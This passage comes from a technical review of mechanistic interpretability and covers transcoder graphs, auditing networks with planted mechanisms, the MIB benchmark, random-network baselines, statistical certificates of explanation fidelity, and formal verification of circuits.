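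The most detailed example is the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". Per-layer transcoders show that two groups of late-layer features contribute to this prediction, one for forms of the word "sell" and one for lists of present-tense verbs. The verb-list features also appeared on 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing such lists, and on none of 20 controls. Reversing the verb-list features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

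The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT's graph, which runs mostly from individual words straight to "sell". So the per-layer graph suggests that the model applies general grammar with a memorised correction, while the CLT graph suggests pure memorisation. The steering results are good evidence that the verb features matter to the model, but not that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. The researchers accept that this graph could contain steps the model doesn't use.

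### Objections to the XOR example

A commenter on the work asked for inputs on which the CLT and the network give clearly different outputs, and suggested using values other than 1 and −1. For example, with a = 3, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network computes e = 3 and outputs 2, although c and d are equal. A table learned from the 16 ordinary inputs would be unlikely to give the same answer.

The researchers liked the suggestion but did not accept that faithfulness just means giving the right outputs on unfamiliar inputs, because two systems could multiply any pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by long multiplication. The reader replied that an unfaithful explanation is a problem only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The dispute makes little difference to anyone who plans to intervene inside a network, since the CLT's graph already gives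 the wrong prediction when e is forced to 0.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer could compute the whole XOR function, and asked whether the missing step matters. The researchers answered that a one-layer CLT can reconstruct the outputs but can't be faithful, because the original network computes the function in two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers replied that they expect the penalty to cause CLTs to miss middle-layer features, and that they were working on more examples.

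They thought the most promising remedy was to penalize each layer's decoder weights separately, so that writing to four layers would incur about four times the penalty of writing to one. A third reader had tried something similar on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. This was only one informal experiment, but it suggests that the shape of the penalty may not be the whole cause. Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer network, a limit of five layers would cut the number of decoders from 3,240 to about 400, but a CLT would then have to record a long-lasting feature more than once.

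### Networks with planted mechanisms

Hand-built networks have to be tiny. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) instead train image networks to use mechanisms they chose, then test whether an auditor can identify those mechanisms.

Each image shows three handwritten digits in red or green ink: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. Digits from 5 to 9 count as large. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the correct output is 1 if the selected digit is large. The network processes each digit with a separate component that outputs a single bit, and it computes its final output from the three bits, so the alignment map is known in advance.

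The auditor sees the network only on images in which large digits are red and small digits are green. A bit could encode the digit's size, its colour, whether it is both large and red, or whether it is large or red. These four interpretations give the same value on every image the auditor has seen. With four interpretations for each of three digits, there are 4³ = 64 candidate abstractions.

Suppose the pointer is a red 7, the left digit a green 2 and the right digit a red 9. The network selects the 9 and outputs 1. Two edits to the 9 are enough to find out how the network reads the right digit:

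| Edit to the right digit | Size | Colour | Both | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recolour the 9 green | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Replace it with a red 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each reading gives a different pair of outputs. The pointer and the left digit also need two tests each, but the auditor can test the left digit only after changing the pointer to select it.

### What an observer can't learn and an experimenter can

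Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error of anyone who only observes. Let V be the set of candidates that fit the observations, and let R(P, P′) be the share of permitted interventions on which candidates P and P′ predict different answers. Whatever method the observer uses to choose an abstraction, there is a possible truth in V for which

expected error ≥ ½ · max R(P, P′)

where the maximum is over all pairs in V. The proof is short. Suppose two candidates disagree on 60% of interventions. The observer has the same data whichever is true, and so chooses in the same way. Whenever the two disagree, the chosen abstraction must be wrong about at least one of them. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 60%, and one of them is at least 30%.

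More data of the same kind can't lower this limit, because small red digits and large green digits never appear. In the experiment, with up to two changes per intervention, the limit averaged 36%. For networks trained only on images where colour matched size, the intended abstraction, which uses size, got 52% of the interventions wrong. Those networks had learned to use colour and had perfect accuracy on the ordinary images.

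An auditor who can intervene does much better. The auditor finds an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, runs it on the network, and discards every candidate that predicted the wrong result. The auditor stops when the remaining candidates agree on every permitted intervention. By the second theorem, if the true abstraction was among the original candidates, every remaining candidate then agrees with the network on every permitted intervention, including those the auditor never ran. This is because the true abstraction always predicts the right result, so it is never discarded, and any candidate that agrees with it also agrees with the network.

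This certificate can hold even when more than one reading survives. Suppose the network reads the pointer as "either large or red". The auditor would need two changes, making the pointer small and green, to get the network to select the left digit, and a third to test that digit. If only two changes are allowed, several readings of the left digit survive, but they make the same predictions for every permitted intervention.

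Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the method on 20 networks with planted readings, 20 trained normally on the task, and 10 designed to break the method's main assumption. With up to two changes to the image at a time, the method never needed more than six interventions. No method can guarantee fewer when all 64 candidates behave differently, because five yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. On average, it changed 8.6 variables in total, against 25.9 when the auditor chose interventions at random.

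The certificates recovered the planted readings on 98% of images. On the rest, a network had failed to follow its planted reading for some digit, and the certificate described what the network did instead. Every certificate was correct whenever the true abstraction was among the candidates, as the theorem guarantees. It is more informative to see how few resources the certificates needed and what happened when the true abstraction was not among the candidates.

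### When the truth is not among the candidates

In the 10 networks designed to break the assumption, the pointer's bit correctly encodes the pointer's size but has no effect on the output. A separate component detects the pointer's colour and controls which digit the network selects. All 64 candidates are wrong because, in each of them, the bit controls the selection.

When the auditor could only edit images, the certificates were still correct about behaviour, because in one candidate the network selects a digit by the pointer's colour. When the auditor could also overwrite the bits, every certificate that covered up to two changes was wrong. The method only runs interventions for which the candidates predict different results. They all predicted that flipping the pointer's bit would change the selection, so the method never ran a test that could show they were all wrong. In some runs it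 flipped the bit as a step towards testing the left digit, then wrongly treated the unchanged output as information about that digit.

The remedy is to run additional interventions chosen at random. Twenty of these exposed 93% of the false certificates. In an audit of 18 networks on a version of the task with continuous colours, the figure was 69%. Such checks can reveal errors in the list of candidates, but passing them doesn't prove that the list is correct.

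The guarantee therefore depends on a person having listed the right abstraction, as does a test of a single proposed algorithm. The method improves on such a test by considering a whole family of algorithms and finding the interventions that distinguish them. These networks also have one bit for each digit. Khanzadeh and colleagues note that if a network instead spreads a variable over many units, someone would first have to learn an alignment map, which could be wrong.

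### Supervised and unsupervised features on the same task

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares interpretability methods on ordinary language models. The models' mechanisms are unknown, so the researchers specify a variable and measure how well each method finds it. They give every method the same models, inputs and interchange interventions.

One task is two-digit addition, where the specified variable is the carried 1. The base might be 17 + 25 and the source 30 + 47. Only the base carries a 1, so replacing its carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. In other tasks, the variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, or a fact about a city, such as its continent. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

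Sparse autoencoders learn their features beforehand, without using the task, whereas distributed alignment search (DAS) trains on the specified algorithm's predictions. The researchers then learn a mask that selects which autoencoder features to swap, and they use the same kind of mask to select neurons. A further baseline swaps the whole activation vector. The table gives IIA averaged over layers, as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets.

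| Variable and model | DAS | Selected neurons | Selected autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Continent, Gemma-2-2B | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country, Gemma-2-2B | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
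| Carried 1, Gemma-2-2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS usually wins, by a wide margin for some variables. Mueller and colleagues call this unsurprising, because DAS is the only method that uses the specified variable to learn its features. It is also trained to do what the benchmark measures. An autoencoder has to find features that work for all kinds of text, and the mask can only choose from those. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS's score as a target for unsupervised methods.

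The comparison between neurons and autoencoder features is fairer because both get the same supervision from the mask. In general, the autoencoder features did no better than neurons, which is evidence against using them to locate known variables. The benchmark doesn't test whether they can find variables that nobody has thought of, which is the main reason for learning features without supervision. A feature that correctly described an unexpected step in the model's reasoning would not improve the score. The comparison also didn't include transcoders.

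No method found the carried 1 convincingly. Results were at chance level for Gemma, and there were only faint signs of the variable in Llama. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have this variable, or may store it non-linearly. A low score for an unsupervised method is therefore ambiguous, because a method that correctly reported no carry variable would also score badly.

MIB includes one small model whose mechanism is known, in a separate set of tests for finding important connections between a network's parts. Mueller and colleagues trained the model to use a particular circuit, so they can check a method's choices against the true connections. A perfect score is 1, and the random baseline scored 0.44. The exact method, which swaps the activations on each connection and measures the effect, scored 0.28, while faster approximations that use gradients scored up to 0.81.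 Yet on GPT-2, whose true circuit nobody knows, the exact method scored best on MIB's measure of how closely a circuit behaves like the full model. They suggest two possible reasons for its poor result on the small model. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and testing connections one at a time can miss effects that appear only when several change together.

### Later results on MIB

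*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of an open competition on MIB. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions. For facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B, the simpler extension raised the average IIA from 75% to 84% for continent, from 58% to 70% for country and from 63% to 72% for language. For the carried 1 in addition, it scored 53%, against 54% for DAS.

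Higher scores on this test don't necessarily mean better explanations. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible map may learn to compute the variable itself, and they call for more controls. They have good reason for concern, since an unrestricted map can provably match any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

Even ordinary DAS can do more than transfer what the network stores. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares it with swapping the network's whole state. At the point where the network reads out its answer, a whole-state swap reproduces the network's own answers on the source inputs, which were right 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the model. With its usual training loss, DAS gave the expected answer 96% to 100% of the time, even though it replaced only part of the state. With a squared-error loss, it did so 86% to 94% of the time. In 555 of 1,103 cases where DAS had an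 inflated effect at that point, its accuracy was also significantly higher than the whole-state swap's. The extra accuracy can't come from the network's own answers, so it presumably comes from training the directions to produce the expected outputs.

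## Statistical and formal certificates for an explanation

Researchers who plant a mechanism in a network can check an explanation against it. For an ordinary network, they have only a score, usually from a sample of tests, and must decide what conclusions it supports. Statistical methods can bound how much of the score might be due to chance. Formal proofs can cover every input in a region, but so far only for very small networks.

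### Explanations of random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis tested so many places that some matched by chance, and it didn't correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the mistake on a version of BERT with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some activations have a statistically significant correlation with whether the sentence is positive, although the network has learned nothing. At the usual 5% threshold, 200 unrelated measurements would produce about 10 such findings.

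A correction for the number of comparisons removes these findings. It doesn't help when an effect is far above chance but appears in random networks too. The paper therefore suggests running the whole analysis again on B random versions of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Sentiment probes did much better than chance at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions at any layer. For parts of speech, the test could distinguish them only at the middle layers. The words themselves carry much of the information, and random layers preserve it.

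A third test examined whether Pythia-160M, a small language model, represents the locations of places. The word embeddings, before any layer had processed them, already accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layers the difference was statistically clear. So the network learns something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

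### Several explanations with the same score

An explanation can beat random networks without being the only good one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* scores an explanation by its average error, which depends on the distribution of questions μ and the error measure D. An interpretability task specifies μ, D and the set of permitted explanations, and it identifies an explanation if only one permitted explanation has the lowest average error. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is exactly one minus the average error when the questions are equally likely interchange interventions and D counts wrong predictions.

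More data can't fix a task that fails this condition. In the two-line network from the first section, which outputs "A or B", swapping A and B changes nothing, so a preference that treats them alike gives no basis for choosing between an explanation with only A and one with only B. The accurate result is that either path is sufficient.

Researchers can narrow the set of permitted explanations, as Saulus and colleagues do by requiring anchors, or ask questions for which the candidate explanations give different answers, as Khanzadeh and colleagues do. The paper recommends narrowing the set when too many models fit the same data, and asking such questions when a network has redundant paths. But narrowing the set is an assumption, and researchers can always narrow it until it favours the explanation they prefer.

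### A bound from 200 tests

Once the task is fixed, estimating an explanation's score is an ordinary sampling problem. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the quantity as

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here D is a distribution of inputs (not the error measure above), Π is a distribution of interventions, and Y is the score of one test, from 0 to 1. For IIA, Y is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

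Suppose a researcher draws n independent tests and the explanation gets an average of 0.90. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded score, gives a lower bound that is correct with 95% probability:

true score ≥ 0.90 − √(ln(1/0.05) / 2n)

With 200 tests, the margin is √(2.996/400) = 0.087, so the bound is about 0.81. With 2,000 tests, the margin is 0.027 and the bound is about 0.87. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it does not account for how much the results vary. For yes-or-no results, an exact binomial calculation gives a bound of about 0.86 from the same 200 tests.

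The 95% confidence level applies only if the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. Suppose the true score is 0.80 and the researcher checks after every 100 tests, stopping as soon as the bound exceeds 0.80. Each check has up to a 5% chance of giving a false certificate, so over ten checks the inequality guarantees only that the total chance is at most 50%. Choosing the best of several explanations causes a similar problem. With 20 candidates, the simplest correction allows each a 0.25% chance of error, which lowers the bound computed from 2,000 tests to about 0.86.

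### Bounds that survive repeated checking

Asiaee's solution to early stopping is a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after every test and has a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true score. One way to build it is to divide the 5% among the tests, giving test n a share of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

These shares add up to 5% however long the testing continues. With Asiaee's two-sided version, a score of 0.90 has a lower bound of 0.71 after 200 tests and 0.83 after 2,000, compared with 0.81 and 0.87 when the number of tests is fixed in advance.

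A second construction uses betting and needs far fewer tests when the results vary little. For each possible true score m, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that m is wrong. If m is right, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The researcher can therefore rule out any m against which the gambler has reached $20. After each result, the gambler's money is multiplied by

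1 + λ(result − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, at most ½ in either direction. If an explanation passes every test, the gambler's money against m = 0.90 can grow by up to 5% a test, and reaches $20 after 62 tests at that rate. In Asiaee's experiments, a model identical to the original needed 64 tests to certify a score of 0.90 this way, and 889 with the Hoeffding version.

The main experiment used a network that classifies handwritten digits. Asiaee reduced one of its hidden layers from 512 units to 256 in several ways, then swapped randomly chosen units between two images in both the original and the reduced network. The score is the share of swaps after which the two networks gave the same answer. The last two columns give the number of tests needed to certify a score of at least 0.90 when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped.

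| How the layer was reduced | Score, 50% swapped | Score, 10% swapped | Tests, Hoeffding | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging units | 0.559 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing those that vary least | 0.689 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Removing units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

With 10% of units swapped, removing a random half of the layer still gets a certificate of 0.90, so a high score in this test is weak evidence that a reduction has kept the parts that matter.

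Asiaee also tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model has to choose the right name. Each test corrupts a sentence, restores the circuit's activations from the original sentence, and measures how much of the lost preference for the right name returns. If the preference falls from 3 to −1 and the circuit brings it back to 2.8, recovery is 3.8/4 = 0.95. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972, and the betting method certified at least 0.90 for every circuit within 118 tests. Recovery is capped at 1, so a circuit that overshoots the original behaviour still scores 1.

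### Looking for failures without biasing the score

After seeing a few failures, a researcher may want to test more interventions like them, but a plain average of the results would make the explanation look worse than it is. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting the results. If an intervention is drawn twice as often as it would be under Π, each of its results counts half as much. A fixed share of the draws still comes from Π, which limits how much any single result can count. If that share is 70%, no weight can exceed 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43.

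The weights keep the estimate unbiased, but adaptive sampling didn't reduce the median number of tests. On a reduction with a true score of about 0.92, certifying a score of at least 0.90 took a median of 1,217 tests with plain random sampling and 3,800 with a sampler that learned from earlier failures. Showing that a poor reduction scored below 0.70 took a median of 88 tests with random sampling and 118 with the adaptive sampler. The adaptive sampler needed fewer tests on three of the five random seeds there, but five seeds are too few to establish which sampler is faster.

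### A valid certificate for the wrong question

In the digit network, the certificate for the same explanation depends heavily on Π. With 10% of units swapped, the merged network matches the original well enough to certify a score of 0.95, but with 50% swapped, 5,000 tests put its score between 0.51 and 0.61.

The bound applies only to Π and D because it compares a sample's average with the average of the distribution that produced the sample. Inputs that never occur in that distribution contribute nothing to either average, and rare inputs contribute little. An explanation could fail on every prompt of a type that makes up 5% of D and still qualify for a certificate of 0.90. If the type makes up one prompt in 10,000, a sample of 2,000 will miss it 82% of the time.

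If the 50% output agreement of Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement model for their 18-layer model came from 2,000 randomly drawn prompts, the Hoeffding lower bound would be about 0.47. That bound would apply to prompts selected in the same way, which excludes easy ones, and to runs without interventions. Their local replacement model would pass all 2,000 tests and earn a bound of 0.97, but only because its error terms guarantee a match. The certificate would be valid but would provide no evidence about mechanism. Asiaee acknowledges that the method estimates a chosen quantity and can't establish that an abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

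### Whether two networks share an interpretation

Another kind of guarantee comes from comparing two networks without first explaining either. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define an implementation of an algorithm as any version of a network that the algorithm correctly abstracts under a permitted class of alignment maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. The distance g between them is the greatest distance from any implementation of one to the nearest implementation of the other.

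Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva prove bounds on g from something measurable. Let r be the error when a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's, in both directions. Then

(r − s) / (L + 1) ≤ g ≤ r + s + 2ω + κ₁ + κ₂

- s adds up how far the two networks' outputs differ and how far each network's layers are from a linear function of its output, and the reverse.
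- L is the most that a small change in a circuit can be magnified in its representation.
- ω is the part of the difference between circuits that the representations miss.
- κ₁ and κ₂ are the spreads of the two sets of implementations, meaning the greatest distance between two members of the same set.

If r is 0.5, s is 0.15, L is 4, ω is 0.05 and each κ is 0.3, then g lies between 0.07 and 1.35. Even if r falls to zero, so that each network's activations perfectly predict the other's, the upper bound is still 0.85. Similar representations can therefore certify similar interpretations only when each interpretation has a narrow range of implementations. An unrestricted class of alignment maps makes that range as wide as possible, for the same reason that it lets any algorithm match any network. It is also hard to make s small, because the output must nearly determine the activations at every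 layer, and early layers usually contain information that the output has lost.

The experiments use a related score called congruity. The researchers make variants of both networks by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. A congruity of 1 means the variant and the other network are equally close on average, and 0 means the variant is always closer.

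Sun and Toneva wrote six transformers by hand to detect whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Four sort the numbers and two count them. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, and was 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the name task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia model family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits. But Sun and Toneva needed those circuits to know which parts they could safely alter, so the method still requires finding a circuit, even though it removes the need to interpret it.

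### Proofs of accuracy

A proof can replace sampling. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and, by a count of its weight matrices, 8,320 weights. Their average accuracy is 99.92%.

Each network's attention head gives the number n about 3.4 times as much weight as n − 1, then copies what it attends to. On the input 3, 10, 9, 5, about 77% of the attention goes to the 10.

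Each proof consists of a program that computes a bound from the weights and a mathematical argument that this bound never exceeds the true accuracy. Running the network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, is a valid proof and requires no explanation of how the network works. A shorter proof uses the explanation to skip most inputs and assumes the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. For example, because the order of the numbers barely matters, one proof checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers and shows that the network does at least as well on every other input as on the worst of the related inputs it checked.

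| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat the network's paths separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% |

Using the explanation, the proof takes about four million times less computation, and the proved accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof further lowers the accuracy much more, because the unexplained remainders add up. If ten small terms can each shift a result by 0.1 in an unknown direction, a proof has to allow for a shift of 1.0, although independent random shifts would typically total about 0.3. One crude bound on a term that hardly affects the real network reduced the proved accuracy to 0.0003%.

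These theorems certify the network's accuracy, and they hold whether or not one accepts the explanation. A short proof with a tight bound is indirect evidence for the explanation, because such a proof would be hard to get from a wrong account of the network. Gross and colleagues found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds.

### Proofs that a circuit matches its network

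Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something about the explanation itself. Their explanations are circuits, meaning parts of a network that run with everything else held at fixed values. They ask whether

|circuit's output − network's output| ≤ δ

for every input within a distance ε of some chosen examples. To find out, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then give it to a verifier. This program either proves that no input in the region breaks the limit, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

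The small network from the first section, which outputs the larger of two numbers, shows how this works. The circuit in this example omits the unit Y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is zero whenever x₁ is larger. If each input may move by 0.5 from the example (5, 3), then x₂ − x₁ is at most 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, so Y₂ is zero throughout the region and the circuit is exact. If each input may move by 1.5, x₂ − x₁ can reach 4.5 − 3.5 = 1, and the circuit's error can reach 0.5. The circuit is wrong in one corner, about 6% of the region, and ten random tests would miss that corner more than half the time.

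Hadad and colleagues compared verified circuits with circuits checked only on the examples. To find either kind, they started from the whole network and removed one part at a time as long as the circuit still passed its check. Each circuit covers three images, usually of the same class.

| Task | Parts in network | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold throughout the region | Parts in verified circuit | Time to find verified circuit |
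|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled circuits took less than a second to find, but most exceeded the limit for some inputs very close to the images. The verified circuits stay within the limit by construction and are only slightly larger. But in the classification tasks, the limit applies only to the score for the correct class, so the circuit could still predict a different class than the network does.

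Larger regions make the circuits less useful as explanations. For digits, increasing ε from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the average size of a verified circuit from 15.8 to 28.8 of the 31 neurons. The values given to the excluded parts also matter. When Hadad and colleagues required a circuit to work with any values those parts take across a region of inputs, the verified circuits for small photographs kept 65.6 of the 72 filters and took 90 minutes to find.

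Removing one part at a time can also stop too early, because a circuit may still work without two of its parts but fail if either one is removed alone. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen under certain conditions. One condition is that if one input produces certain values in one part of the network and another input produces certain values in a different part, some single input produces both sets of values. Even the network that picks the larger number doesn't meet this condition, because Y₁ and Y₂ are never both positive.

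Verification is hard in general, and the largest network here has 72 filters. Hadad and colleagues expect their method to scale to larger networks as verifiers improve, but they say verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

### Circuits that don't depend on a few examples

A verified circuit may still depend on which examples the researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this by running a discovery method many times, each time deleting every example with probability p. They keep a part if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than τ, and otherwise make no decision. With high confidence, the decisions they do make stay the same after up to r additions, deletions or substitutions in the set of examples, where

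r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

If τ is 0.95 and p is 0.9, r is 5, but each run uses only about a tenth of the examples.

Anani and colleagues tested the method on image networks and GPT-2 small. Leaving out the undecided parts gave circuits that were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images and, in GPT-2, had up to 80% fewer connections. These measurements are the evidence that the circuits are better, because the theorem guarantees only stability. A discovery method that ignored the examples and always returned the same circuit would also satisfy the theorem.
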